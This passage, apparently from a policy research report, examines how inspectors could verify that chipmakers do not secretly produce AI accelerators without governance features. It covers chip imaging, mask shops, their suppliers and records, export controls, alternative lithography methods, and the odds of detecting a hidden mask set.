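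X-rays may eventually make it possible to see a chip's wiring without destroying the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology And Inspection For The Chiplet Era* describes a technique from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute that shows structures as small as four nanometres and records 14,000 image points per second. At the finest resolution, a cube one micrometre on a side contains more than 15 million points, so imaging it would take about 19 minutes. Imaging a square millimetre of chip to a depth of one micrometre would take about 35 years.

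Courbon (2019) likewise reports that, at the time, X-rays could cover a few dozen cubic micrometres and slicing with an ion beam a few hundred, whereas conventional delayering could cover a whole chip. The most detailed X-ray methods also need a particle accelerator as their light source. For now, X-ray methods suit a laboratory that has found one suspicious spot and wants to examine it more closely before destroying it.

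### Teaching software to read the images

Nobody could compare this many images by eye, so the verifier also needs software that can trace wires and contacts in a noisy photograph. This software learns from example images, which are scarce. According to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026), delayering and photographing even one chip takes so much time and equipment that a single organisation struggles to collect enough of them. Chip companies have the most material, but sharing their images would reveal their designs.

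*Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (Lee, Wilson and colleagues, August 2026) showed that synthetic images can partly make up for a shortage of real ones. Lee and colleagues started with 505 small images of a smart-card chip. One neural network learned what the chip's layouts generally look like and produced 5,000 new ones. A second turned these layouts into realistic microscope images, including noise. The team then trained a third network on the synthetic images alone and tested it on real ones.

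They scored it by overlap, which is the area marked as circuitry in both the network's output and the reference, divided by the area marked in either. The network scored 0.918, and an identical one trained on 350 real images scored 0.904. The difference is small, but it suggests that a laboratory can train such software without a large collection of real chips. None of the invented layouts closely matched a real one, so a company could share the trained network at much less risk to its designs.

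The test used images of one simple chip taken at one microscope setting. It measured how well the network traced shapes, not whether anyone could use it to find a changed circuit. An overlap of 0.918 leaves disagreement over about 8% of the marked area. Most of that could be harmless imprecision along the edges of wires, but a network could also score well and still show a broken wire as intact. Lee and colleagues list such errors, including false short circuits, as something to measure next.

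In this scheme, the chip's owner trains the network and gives only the finished software to an outside laboratory. This works if the owner wants to catch tampering by someone else. If the host itself might be cheating, the verifier would have to train the network, perhaps with a few sample images from the host.

Even then, the verifier would need to know how often its software missed changes on the accelerator being inspected, since results from a smart card or a 28-nanometre chip might not carry over. The red team's method from 2022 would be a cheap way to find out, because nobody would have to manufacture an altered chip. Before each inspection, someone could plant a few dozen changes in a copy of the agreed layout, including broken wires as well as swapped cells, and count how many the laboratory found.

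## Mask shops, their machines and the records they keep

If a laboratory found an altered wire in a finished accelerator, inspectors would want to know which shop made the mask for that layer. Very few shops can make masks for the finest layers, and most of those belong to chipmakers, but many more can make masks for the coarser layers.

### Who makes advanced masks

A captive mask shop belongs to a chipmaker and supplies its fabs, while a merchant shop sells to other companies. Captive shops have about 65% of the semiconductor mask market and merchants about 35%, according to SEMI figures cited in Liu (2026), *掩膜版* ("Photomasks"), a report for the Chinese broker Dongguan Securities. The captive share is higher below 28 nanometres, where TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC make most of their own masks. Those masks reveal much about a fab's process, which the fabs want to keep secret.

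According to Photronics' *Form 10-K*, the American mask maker's annual report for the year to October 2025, many chipmakers once sold or closed their mask shops because the machines were expensive and hard to keep busy. Later, some captive shops, which chipmakers own, invested faster than the independent merchants to keep up with new chip generations, and captives regained most of the market. Work has recently begun moving back to the merchants.

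The largest merchants are Photronics and two Japanese companies, Tekscend and Dai Nippon Printing (DNP). According to Tekscend's account in Wang, memory chipmakers were long reluctant to outsource sensitive masks because they feared for their intellectual property. The company says demand from AI has now left them short of capacity, so they are outsourcing more masks, though not the most advanced EUV ones. Photronics' chief executive, George Macricostas, says in MarketBeat's *Photronics Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) that captive shops are also outsourcing masks for leading-edge memory and logic chips.

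These accounts are compatible, because even the most advanced chip needs dozens of ordinary masks. Only a few critical layers in a set need the finest process, and chipmakers use cheaper masks for the rest, according to *关于深圳市龙图光罩股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复* (2026), the Chinese mask maker Longtu Photomask's reply to Shanghai Stock Exchange questions about a share issue. The masks for one accelerator could therefore come from the fab's own shop and several merchants, and the mask register would have to cover them all.

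When a merchant mask shop sells a mask, both the shop and its customer record the sale. Intel has its own mask shop, so an order from an Intel fab stays within the company. The shops that matter most to a verifier may likewise belong to the company under inspection, and there may be no outside customer whose records could be checked against theirs.

Merchant mask shops may take on more of the critical work. Photronics is developing masks for 7 nanometres and below, including EUV masks, and Macricostas expects customers to qualify the company's 8-nanometre masks in South Korea through fiscal 2027. A verifier would then have more shops to inspect, but a second company would also hold records of more orders.

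### Who supplies the mask shops

Mask shops depend on a few suppliers. Photronics buys its blanks mainly from Japan and South Korea. Hoya, a Japanese company, makes both blanks and finished masks, so it competes with some of the shops that need blanks. KLA in the United States and Lasertec in Japan sell the inspection machines.

Longtu Photomask names two Japanese companies, JEOL and NuFlare, among the world's few suppliers of electron-beam mask writers. Another is IMS Nanofabrication in Austria, which Intel acquired in the 2010s before selling a stake to TSMC. To find out where IMS's machines had gone, a verifier might therefore have to ask a company partly owned by the chipmakers the verifier was inspecting.

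Longtu reports that an electron-beam writer takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and requires a deposit of 30–50%. Installation and adjustment bring the total time to more than two years. Fabs then spend another 18 to 24 months evaluating a new supplier of masks for 40 nanometres and below. A government could tell its own fab to speed up the evaluation, but it could not make a Japanese factory deliver the machine sooner. If the machine suppliers reported their sales, a verifier could learn of a new advanced mask shop long before it finished its first mask.

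Money is less of an obstacle, because a state could afford several mask production lines. Longtu wants to raise up to 1.46 billion yuan, roughly $200 million, for one with a capacity of 15,000 masks at 40 to 28 nanometres.

Supplier records are much less useful for coarser masks, because a shop can write those with a laser. Longtu uses only lasers for processes of 130 nanometres and above, and both lasers and electron beams for finer ones. A Chinese equipment maker's 2026 draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing describes the maker as one of three companies in China with direct-writing products for mask making (in the chapter *業務*, "Business"). A Chinese shop could therefore buy a laser writer from a Chinese supplier without any foreign company knowing.

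A host could disable a governance feature by changing a coarse layer of the chip, such as an accelerator's upper wiring. This wiring is much wider than the transistors, so a less advanced shop could make a substitute mask for it, and a verifier who watched only the most advanced shops would miss that mask. The host would still have to bring the mask to a scanner to use it, so a checkpoint at the fab may be more practical than an inspector in every mask shop in the country.

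### China's mask shops

Among China's mask shops, SMIC's own matters most because SMIC manufactures Huawei's AI processors. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute report that SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. They expect China's older scanners to be able to print the 1.6 million processor chips that Huawei wants in 2026. According to Longtu, very few companies in China can mass-produce masks below 28 nanometres, and the independent shops that publish their progress cannot yet do so. SMIC therefore probably makes the critical masks for Huawei's processors itself.

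The table combines Liu's figures with Longtu's.

| Independent Chinese shop | What it supplies now | What it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Longtu Photomask | Masks for 90 nm in volume, samples for 65 nm | A line for 40–28 nm |
| Luxin, in which Newway Photomask has invested | Full sets for 90 nm and above, single masks for 40 and 28 nm | Full sets for 40 nm, then a second phase for 28–14 nm |
| Qingyi Photomask | Masks for 150 nm in small volumes | 90 nm in 2026, 28 nm in 2027–28 |

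One number cannot describe what a mask shop can make. A customer has accepted individual masks from Luxin for 28 nanometres, for example, but Luxin is still trying to get a full 40-nanometre set approved. A host that wanted to replace one mask would need only the ability to make individual masks.

Another company, New Ray Mask in Guangzhou, has begun preparing to list on the stock market, according to DIGITIMES's *Former SMIC CEO targets China photomask IPO after 12-inch wafer bet* (2026). Its chairman is Tzu-yin Chiu, a former chief executive of SMIC. The finest process it can serve is unclear.

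Stock exchange listings help a verifier because listed companies must publish details of their business. Longtu's reply to the exchange gives the processes it can serve, the kinds of machines it uses and the hours its mask writers ran. SMIC has less reason to publish such details about its mask shop, because a captive shop has no investors of its own.

According to Liu, domestic makers supply about 10% of China's semiconductor masks, though this figure probably excludes the masks SMIC makes for itself. Foreign companies supply most of the rest, partly from plants in China. Photronics has two plants there and runs a joint venture with DNP in Xiamen. Nenni's *Photomask in shortage from China and AI chip development* relays a 2023 report that Chinese demand was helping to keep Photronics, DNP and Toppan (now Tekscend) at full capacity. Some Chinese customers paid extra for faster delivery.

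Foreign ownership of a plant in China helps a verifier because the parent company receives the plant's accounts, so figures for sales and purchases of materials exist outside China. But the plant and its staff are subject to Chinese law, and the government could order them to make a mask in secret. A hundred missing blanks would also be easy to overlook in the accounts of a company that supplies 636 customers.

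China's share is likely to grow. Longtu lists more than a dozen Chinese chipmakers that are building or expanding fabs, mostly for 28 nanometres and above, and expects them to buy many more masks from domestic shops. As those shops improve, a larger share of the records will exist only in China.

### Export controls

Export controls on chip-making equipment cover scanners and many other machines. Fedasiuk and Torres report that the Dutch government has banned exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. In September 2024, it extended its licence requirements to more of the older immersion scanners and to measurement and inspection tools. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department restricted more types of equipment, along with software that could adapt older scanners for multiple patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres want stricter rules for scanners, their components and their maintenance, but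 they do not discuss masks, blanks or mask writers.

About 40 countries, not including China, coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its control list covers masks designed for chips that are themselves on the list, the mirrored blanks for EUV masks, and mask-making machines that use electron, ion or laser beams and exceed a certain precision. Whether the list covers the masks for a given accelerator depends on how the country classifies the chip. Exporters need a licence for listed items, but each government decides whether to grant it and may add its own rules.

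The entry for EUV blanks has little effect on China's present AI chips, because SMIC prints those chips from conventional quartz masks. Controls on precise mask writers and inspection machines matter more for them.

Export licences could help a verifier because the exporter normally has to identify the machine, the buyer and the intended use, which leaves a record with a government outside China. But export controls also encourage China to develop its own machines and blanks, which would leave no foreign record. Longtu names the controls as one reason for the shortage of advanced Chinese mask makers, and tells investors the shortage is an opportunity. An agreement might therefore produce better records if it let China buy registered mask writers than if it barred the sales, though the seller's government would have to accept that China's mask shops would improve.

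### What the records would reveal

Every mask leaves records, from the purchase of the blank to the destruction of the plate. A record is most useful to a verifier when someone outside the host's control has a matching copy.

| Record | What it would reveal | Who normally holds it | Copy outside the host's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank purchases | How many plates the shop could have written, and of what type | Mask shop and blank supplier | Usually, in Japan or South Korea |
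| Customer orders | Who wanted which masks, and when | Mask shop and customer | Only if one of them is abroad |
| Mask data files | The exact pattern | Mask shop, and sometimes the fab or designer | Only if one of them is abroad |
| Writer logs | When each machine ran, and for how long | Mask shop | At most, running totals seen by the manufacturer's service staff |
| Inspection reports | Which plates existed, and what defects they had | Mask shop, and sometimes the customer | Only if the customer is abroad |
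| Repair logs | Where someone altered a pattern | Mask shop | Normally none |
| Shipping papers | When a mask left, and where it went | Mask shop, carrier and fab | Customs records, if the mask crossed a border |
| Scrap records | How many plates the shop wrote off | Mask shop | Normally none |

The type of blank a mask shop buys gives a clue to its work. Longtu describes three types. Masks for 130 nanometres and above usually have a plain chromium film. For finer processes, critical masks have an extra layer of molybdenum and silicon that shifts the phase of the light to sharpen the image. At 28 nanometres and below, some critical layers need a thinner, opaque film of molybdenum and silicon. A shop that declared only work for older processes would have trouble explaining a delivery of blanks with this opaque film.

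The number of blanks a shop buys is harder to interpret. If four in five masks come out good, a full set of 100 takes 125 blanks, but a busy shop may use many thousands a year. Photronics's annual pricing agreements with its suppliers do not commit it to a minimum quantity, so a sudden change in its purchases would not necessarily look odd. A host could also stockpile blanks before the verification agreement began. To make this harder, the parties could require blank makers to engrave a serial number on every blank and report it to the verifier, and require mask shops to declare the blanks they already had.

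A supplier can be outside the host's control and still not be neutral. If China were checking Intel, the records of mask blank purchases would be held in countries allied with the United States, and Chinese inspectors might trust those records little more than Intel's own. The inspectors would probably also want to visit the factories that make the blanks.

**Customer orders.** A merchant mask shop's order should name the customer, the layers and the delivery date, and the customer should have the same information. Photronics says most of its customers use several mask suppliers, so the verifier would need records from every shop that made masks for a chip. If Huawei ordered a mask from SMIC, both companies would have copies of the order, but the Chinese government could have them alter both.

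Mask data files are the most revealing records because they contain the pattern itself. The designer may have only the layout from which someone else prepared the mask data, but that would be enough for a comparison by simulation. For a chip that an American company designs and TSMC manufactures, the layout exists in both the United States and Taiwan. For a Huawei chip, the original and all the copies might be in China. A shop could load a secret file from a portable drive and delete it afterwards, but the mask-writing machine would still have spent hours drawing the pattern.

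**Writer logs.** Longtu reports that writing one mask can take from tens of minutes to more than ten hours, and that writing limits a shop's output. Mask makers therefore measure capacity in writer hours. If each mask took ten hours, a hidden set of 100 masks would occupy one machine for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous writing. A shop at full capacity would have to delay other customers' orders to make room for it.

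A shop with idle mask writers could use them to make secret masks. Longtu's new plant in Zhuhai used its writers for 6,077 of the 18,469 available hours in 2025. The remaining 12,392 hours would have been enough for more than 1,200 masks at ten hours each. The plant opened only in March and makes masks for older processes, but the same problem would arise at any shop with spare capacity. The available hours also exclude maintenance and research, and a host could use either as cover for secret work. A verifier would therefore want a meter on each writer that records whenever the beam is on, whatever the stated purpose.

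Photronics inspects each mask several times during manufacture, so even a good mask leaves more than one inspection report. A verifier could match these reports with the writer log and ask for an explanation of any plate that was written but never inspected. A host could skip the inspections for a hidden mask, but would then risk printing an undetected defect on every chip.

**Repair logs** are the only records that would show directly that a technician had cut or added a connection, but they are also the records the verifier is least likely to be able to check against an outside copy. Inspection images from before and after a repair would be better evidence than the technician's description, if the host had committed to the earlier image before the repair began.

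**Shipping papers.** Merchant mask shops ship masks in sturdy plastic boxes. A shipment from Japan to a Chinese fab would leave customs records in both countries. A captive shop next to its fab may not need a carrier. If Intel sends masks from Oregon to its fab in Arizona, a carrier may have a record, but customs would not. Masks for its fabs in Ireland and Israel would pass through customs.

Masks also leave the shop quickly. Photronics typically ships an order one day to three weeks after receiving it, and customers sometimes want the masks for the first few layers within 24 hours of sending the design data. An inspector who visited once a month could miss a mask entirely, so the verifier would need permanent staff on site or records sent as the work happened.

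Every blank a mask shop has bought should end up as a delivered mask, a reject, a test plate or part of the remaining stock. The easiest way to hide a good mask is to report it as a reject. Suppose a shop used 1,000 blanks and rejected 20% of them, but reported 30%. It would have 100 unreported good masks, enough for a complete set. No supplier or customer could contradict the false figure, so the verifier would have to see the rejected plates before the shop destroyed them.

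The writer, repair and scrap records are among the most informative, but they are also the easiest for the host to falsify. The blank suppliers' records are harder to falsify but don't show what the shop drew on the plates. A verifier would need both kinds, and its chance of catching a hidden mask set would depend on how many of the host's records it could check independently.

### Printing without conventional masks

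A host could avoid most of these records by writing a layer directly onto the wafer with an electron beam. Single-beam machines are too slow for volume production, so several companies have tried to build faster ones with many beams. Most failed, according to *Security Lithography*, an undated account by the American company Multibeam of its own machine. That machine uses an array of electron-beam columns, and David Lam, Multibeam's chief executive, puts the speed of a six-module version at 60 wafers an hour.

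At that speed, one machine would need about 13,300 hours, or 18 months, to write 80 layers on each of 10,000 wafers. That rules out secret mass production on a single machine. But writing one layer on the same wafers would take only a week, and one layer on 200 wafers would take less than three and a half hours. Fedasiuk and Torres give a speed of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the immersion scanners common in China. Direct writing is several times slower, but that would hardly hinder a host that wanted to change just one layer.

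Resolution is a bigger limitation. Lam describes the machine as best suited to processes of 45 nanometres and above. *行業概覽* ("Industry overview"), another chapter of the Chinese equipment maker's prospectus, gives 100 nanometres as the finest line that direct writing achieves in production, compared with 2 nanometres for lithography with masks. A resolution of 45 or 100 nanometres would be too coarse for an advanced accelerator's transistors but might be fine enough for some of its upper wiring. A fab that prints covered chips should therefore have to register its direct-writing machines as well as its scanners.

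Multibeam also proposes using direct writing to give each chip a different identity number, which conventional masks cannot do. The number would preferably be written in the lowest layer of vertical connections and be linked to a secure database, so that inspectors could trace a chip to the wafer it came from. However, a machine that can write a different number on each chip can also leave out a connection on any chip its operator chooses. The host would therefore have to commit to the machine's data files in advance, as it would for a mask, and the verifier would have to check samples of what the machine wrote.

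Nanoimprint presses a patterned template, or mould, into a soft film on the wafer. The Chinese start-up Prinano says it has used this method to validate mass production of optical chips on 8-inch wafers without deep-ultraviolet scanners, at a tenth of the usual cost (Liu, 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, South China Morning Post). Liu reports that people in the industry disagree about whether nanoimprint can achieve high volumes and good yields, or make other kinds of chips. Optical chips are much simpler than accelerators, which are also made on larger wafers.

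A host would not need a fast imprinting machine to change one layer. Printing 10,000 wafers in 30 days of continuous work requires about 14 an hour, and printing 200 in a week requires slightly more than one an hour. Aligning the imprinted layer with the ones a scanner had printed beneath it would be harder than reaching those speeds, and even a slight misalignment could ruin the chip.

Nanoimprint templates suit a register fairly well because they are physical objects that someone has to make. Tekscend already sells them along with its masks, according to Morningstar's *Tekscend Photomask Corp*, so inspectors could find both in the same shop. But a template is harder to inspect than a mask because its features are the same size as those in the finished pattern. A hole that measures 80 nanometres on a mask would measure only 20 on a template.

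Templates are also easier to copy. A shop can write one master template with an electron beam and press working copies from it. The writer log would show one job however many copies the shop made, so the register would need an entry for each copy. The verifier would also have to keep the master under seal between uses.

### The move to 12-inch masks

The industry has used 6-inch masks for decades, but chipmakers want larger ones for High-NA EUV scanners. With a 6-inch mask, these scanners print about 430 square millimetres in one exposure, half the area other scanners print. That is too small for an 800-square-millimetre accelerator. To make such a chip with 6-inch masks, a designer can divide it into smaller pieces, or the fab can print each half of a layer separately and join the two (stitching).

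TSMC (2026) and ASML announced a joint initiative in September 2026 to introduce 12-inch masks, which would remove the need for stitching. TSMC intends to start volume production with High-NA scanners in 2030, using 6-inch masks at first. The companies aim to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and scanners that use them ready for advanced production by 2033. Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the clock*, reports that they also plan to begin qualifying production lines and suppliers by 2031.

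Samsung and Intel have made looser commitments. In a joint announcement with Samsung, ASML (2026) says that Samsung will join the initiative and plans to use High-NA scanners for memory chips by 2028, but gives no date for larger masks. In a separate announcement, ASML (2026) and Intel say that Intel already uses High-NA scanners for some layers of a laptop processor. They support a move to "6x12-inch" masks, also without a date. Chen (2026) points out in *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks* that only TSMC attached a schedule.

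Descriptions of the size differ, so an agreement that relies on them could be ambiguous. A "12-inch mask", for example, may be a rectangle with one short side. A register would stay useful longer if it covered any plate or template that carries a pattern for printing part of a chip, whatever its size or shape.

If a fab stitched one layer of an accelerator from two masks, the register would have to list two patterns for that layer and show that every finished wafer had received both, since a host might replace only one. Inspectors would also have to examine the join, where wires cross from one mask's area to the other's. With a 12-inch mask, the layer would again need only one pattern.

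Larger, 12-inch masks need new blanks, and probably new writers, inspection machines, carrying pods and storage equipment. ASML and Intel list mask makers, automation suppliers, design-software companies and materials suppliers among their partners in the effort. The new equipment gives a verifier an opportunity that no longer exists for 6-inch masks, whose machines are already in use around the world. If an agreement were in place before deliveries began, the manufacturers could report every 12-inch writer from the first one sold. They could also build a sealed device into each writer to sign its log, instead of adding one later in a working factory. Signature checks could be built into the new scanners in the same way.

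The companies would have to decide on such features early, since they plan to start qualifying equipment by 2031 and suppliers need years to design it. Even then, 12-inch masks would cover only the layers that a fab prints with High-NA scanners. The chip's other layers would still need 6-inch masks, as would every layer of a Chinese accelerator as long as SMIC has no EUV machines.

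## Whether an undeclared second mask set could be detected

Inspectors who could read every mask writer's log and count every blank might still miss a hidden mask set. Their chances of detecting it would depend on how many masks the host made, where the chips went and how many people had to keep the secret. Nobody has measured any of this for masks, so a calculation has to start from assumed numbers, but it can still show which kinds of cheating would be hard to hide.

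### What one hidden set could produce

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 chips that each fill the scanner's 858-square-millimetre field. If a hidden mask set printed 10,000 wafers, it would produce about 600,000 of these chips, or 360,000 if 60% of them worked. Huawei, by comparison, wants 1.6 million processor chips in 2026.

The figure of 10,000 wafers is an assumption. An old trade article in Silicon Semiconductor mentions a few thousand wafers per mask set for processors and memory chips made in high volume. Even 3,000 wafers would give 180,000 large chips before losses.

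A far smaller run could also matter. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, but may miss smaller ones. At a 60% yield, a host could fill a data centre of that size with chips from about 280 wafers.

Chips made with an undeclared mask set would also be hard to spot among the many chips whose owners are already unknown. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

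### The chance of picking a bad chip

Aarne and Petrie's plan to examine one finished device in a thousand relies on a standard formula. Suppose a pool contains n bad chips, meaning chips without a working governance feature, and inspectors pick each chip in the pool with probability p. Each bad chip escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one is therefore:

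1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 1,000 bad chips and a sampling rate p of 1 in 1,000, the probability of sampling at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the probability of "none being sampled", which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or 37%.

The chance of detection rises quickly with the number of bad chips. At the same sampling rate, inspectors would have a 95% chance of picking at least one bad chip if there were 3,000. If there were 12,000, the output of 200 wafers before losses, the host would have about a six-in-a-million chance of escaping detection.

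Inspectors could instead fix the size of the sample. If 2% of a large pool is bad and they pick 150 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one bad chip (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The size of the pool hardly affects this result. In a pool of 1.6 million chips, 2% would be 32,000, the output of about 530 wafers before losses.

Very small samples are much less useful. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* that a foundry could use a separate mask for only part of a batch, so a laboratory cannot clear the batch by taking a few chips apart. If 2% of the chips were bad, a sample of five would include a bad one less than 10% of the time.

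The laboratory also has to recognise a bad chip. If it recognised only half of them, the sample of 150 would give a 78% chance of detection, and inspectors would need 300 chips to get back to 95%. Some changes might escape detection every time. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with opposite functions that look nearly identical from the back of a chip, such as a cell that supplies a constant 0 and one that supplies a constant 1. A host could conceivably swap one for the other to hold a governance feature permanently off, and a larger sample would not help if the laboratory imaged only the layer seen from the back.

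A nondestructive test would let inspectors check far more chips. Ashok and colleagues used a quantum diamond microscope to map the magnetic fields produced by currents in chips, and software to group the maps without labels showing which chips had been altered. This method would suit a pool in which most chips came from registered masks and some did not, because inspectors would not need a known-good chip for comparison.

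They worked with programmable chips whose packages they had opened. The smallest Trojans they detected had trigger circuits that made up 0.5% of the chip's logic. They did not consider changes that only reroute wires, which a host could use to disconnect a feature. Their microscope covers about 14 square millimetres at a time and takes one to five minutes for each area, so an accelerator of 800 square millimetres would take between one and five hours.

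### Chips that never enter the pool

All of these percentages assume that the hidden set's chips are in the pool. Aarne and Petrie would draw their sample from devices that come off the supervised production line. If a host took its hidden wafers out by another route and used the chips in a secret data centre, n would be zero, and inspectors could examine every declared chip in the country without detecting the hidden set.

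Inspectors could improve their chances by also sampling chips in data centres, where a chip from an undeclared wafer might sit beside declared ones. Identity numbers in the chips would help. nacicankaya's Substack post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes an industry-standard number that a fab writes into each chip by blowing tiny fuses. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. Inspectors can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

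nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish a hash of its whole record of these numbers, and a new hash whenever it adds a batch. Nobody could then quietly delete a chip from the record. But a chip from a hidden set might never have been in the record. nacicankaya considers this threat "somewhat contrived", because it requires secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That is reasonable for chips TSMC has already made, but a state that planned to break an agreement would leave its chips out from the start.

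The host would still have to put a number on each hidden chip. If it invented one, an inspector who read the chip would find no matching entry. If it copied a declared chip's number, inspectors could discover the duplicate by reading both chips.

Suppose 600,000 hidden chips each had a declared twin with the same number, and inspectors read the numbers of one chip in 1,000 from each group. They would expect to find 0.6 matching pairs, which gives a 45% chance of finding at least one. If they read one chip in 100, they would expect 60 pairs and would almost certainly find at least one. Inspectors would need access to both groups, so the numbers alone would not reveal a secret data centre. If an informant or a smuggler brought out a hidden chip, inspectors could use its number to prove where it came from.

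### The chance of exposing the masks

Undeclared masks might be discovered even if the chips made with them never were. Suppose each undeclared mask has a 5% chance of being discovered, perhaps because a blank is missing or a mask writer ran at an odd time, and that these chances are independent. The formula for chips then applies to masks, with n as the number of undeclared masks.

| Assumed chance of exposing each mask | One mask | Three masks | 80 masks |
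|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 55% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | Over 99.99% |

If each undeclared mask has a 5% chance of leaving a trace that somebody notices, a complete set of 80 will almost certainly be detected, but a host that substitutes only three masks has an 86% chance of going undetected. To have an even chance of detecting a three-mask substitution, inspectors would need records good enough to detect each mask about 20% of the time.

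A hidden mask set is exposed only if inspectors recognise the trace it leaves. Suppose a shop makes 10,000 masks a year and the entry for one mask in 1,000 contains an innocent mistake. Inspectors would then have ten discrepancies to explain every year. If hidden masks added one discrepancy for every 20 masks on average, a set of 80 would add four and a set of three would add 0.15. Inspectors might notice four discrepancies within six weeks that all involved the same kind of blank, but they would probably take one extra discrepancy in a year for another clerical error.

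Faster mask writers also make undeclared masks harder to detect, because each mask takes up less machine time. Semiconductor Digest reports that a new multi-beam writer at the mask maker Tekscend cuts the writing time for complex masks from several days to between 7 and 12 hours. Eighty such masks would occupy the machine for 23 to 40 days, but a shop could write three within a day and a half.

*Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) suggests another clue in the mask writer's log, the writing time. An electron beam needs more time to draw a denser pattern, so a mask with extra circuitry might take longer than its declared pattern should. This would work best for large additions. If a host left a one-square-millimetre block out of the declared design for an 800-square-millimetre chip, the writing time might differ by about 0.1%, and a single undeclared connection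 would change it by far less. Multi-beam writers take about the same time whatever the pattern, so this clue is becoming unavailable at the most advanced mask shops.

### When people hide the evidence together

The 98% figure assumes that each of the 80 masks has an independent chance of being exposed. In practice, one manager might delete a week from the shop's log and remove the traces of every mask together. If the masks were always found or missed together, the chance of exposing a set of 80 would be 5%, the same as for a single mask. If the host split the work into five jobs, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance would be 23%. The figure for a complete set could lie almost anywhere between 5% and 98%, depending on how much of the evidence the same people control.

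Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, examine what happens when people at different stages of chip production conspire. They rate the threat of a hardware Trojan at 10 out of 10 when the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines circuits from several suppliers) all take part. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They consider the designer more dangerous than the manufacturer because the designer knows which rare condition could trigger the Trojan without testers noticing. They also want testing secured, since a corrupt tester could pass altered chips.

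The ratings only rank the threats, so they can't serve as probabilities in a detection formula. The ranking also may not apply to masks, because a corrupt designer can put a back door into an agreed design, but only someone with access to a scanner can print from an undeclared mask.

Rekhi and colleagues reason that more conspirators can insert more Trojans, which makes it more likely that at least one survives inspection, and an attacker needs only one. A host with a hidden mask set, by contrast, has to keep every mask secret, so each additional mask makes detection more likely unless the same people can hide them all.

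Collusion weakens layered inspections in the same way. Aarne and Petrie describe their checks as "several, largely independent layers of detection". If each of four independent layers missed a violation 20% of the time, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time. But if one ministry controlled the fab, the test laboratory and the random assignment of chips to laboratories, a violation that escaped one check might escape them all, and the chance of missing it could rise to 20%.

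A larger conspiracy does include more people who might talk. Suppose each person who understands the scheme has a 1% chance of informing the verifier in any year. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one informs is 63% within a year and 95% within three years. With five, the chance is 5% within a year and 14% within three. Colleagues who fear the same punishment may all stay silent, so these risks are not independent either.

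A host could limit how many people know about the deception. Dorschel and colleagues note that one person with access to the design files can swap cells, and an otherwise uncompromised production line will then manufacture the altered design. The mask shop's staff could mistake the altered file for a routine revision. The file's hash would reveal the change at a shop under inspection, but nobody would check it at an undeclared shop.

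Intelligence agencies can also help detect an undeclared mask set. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, international inspectors have investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and in three of them they learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Intelligence would probably be less effective at finding masks, because a few extra masks are much harder to spot than a nuclear plant.

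### A complete second set

Allowing for rejects, a hidden set of 80 masks would take about 100 blanks and 1,000 hours on a mask writer. Suppliers' records could reveal the extra blanks, and meters on the writers could reveal the extra hours.

Using the set would leave a larger trace than making it. Printing 80 layers on 10,000 wafers takes 800,000 exposures. At an immersion scanner's 275 wafers an hour, that is about 2,900 scanner hours, or 12 days with ten scanners running continuously. Meters on the scanners would show this scanner time even if the host kept the masks' names out of the log.

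The fab would also have to account for 10,000 wafers, and the obvious way to hide them is to report them as scrap. A fab that started 50,000 wafers a month could hide 10,000 in a year by overstating its scrap rate by only 1.7 percentage points, so inspectors would have to see the scrapped wafers. Someone would also have to get the 10,000 wafers past the gate, and they would fill 400 of the carriers that fabs use to move wafers, at 25 to a carrier.

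*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests three ways to catch a declared fab that under-reports its output: instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of materials, and permanent monitoring of the fab's gates. None of them requires inspectors to know anything about masks.

After leaving the fab, the chips would still need memory and packaging. If each of 360,000 working accelerators used five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the host would need 1.8 million stacks, and only three companies make nearly all of the supply. An unexplained order of that size would be much easier to notice than 100 missing blanks, but a host that made its own memory would leave no record of such an order abroad.

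A run of 280 wafers would leave mask-making traces just as large, but its other traces would be smaller. It would take about 81 hours of scanner time in total, and the wafers would fit in a dozen carriers.

A host might not need to make a second set. Today's accelerators mostly lack the governance features an agreement would require, and the mask sets for them already exist. A host could keep one of those sets and report it as destroyed. Blank purchases and writer logs from after the agreement would not show the retained set. Inspectors would have to register existing sets at the start, compare the list with past production and watch the destruction of any set the agreement did not allow. After that, they would depend on evidence from scanners, wafers and chips.

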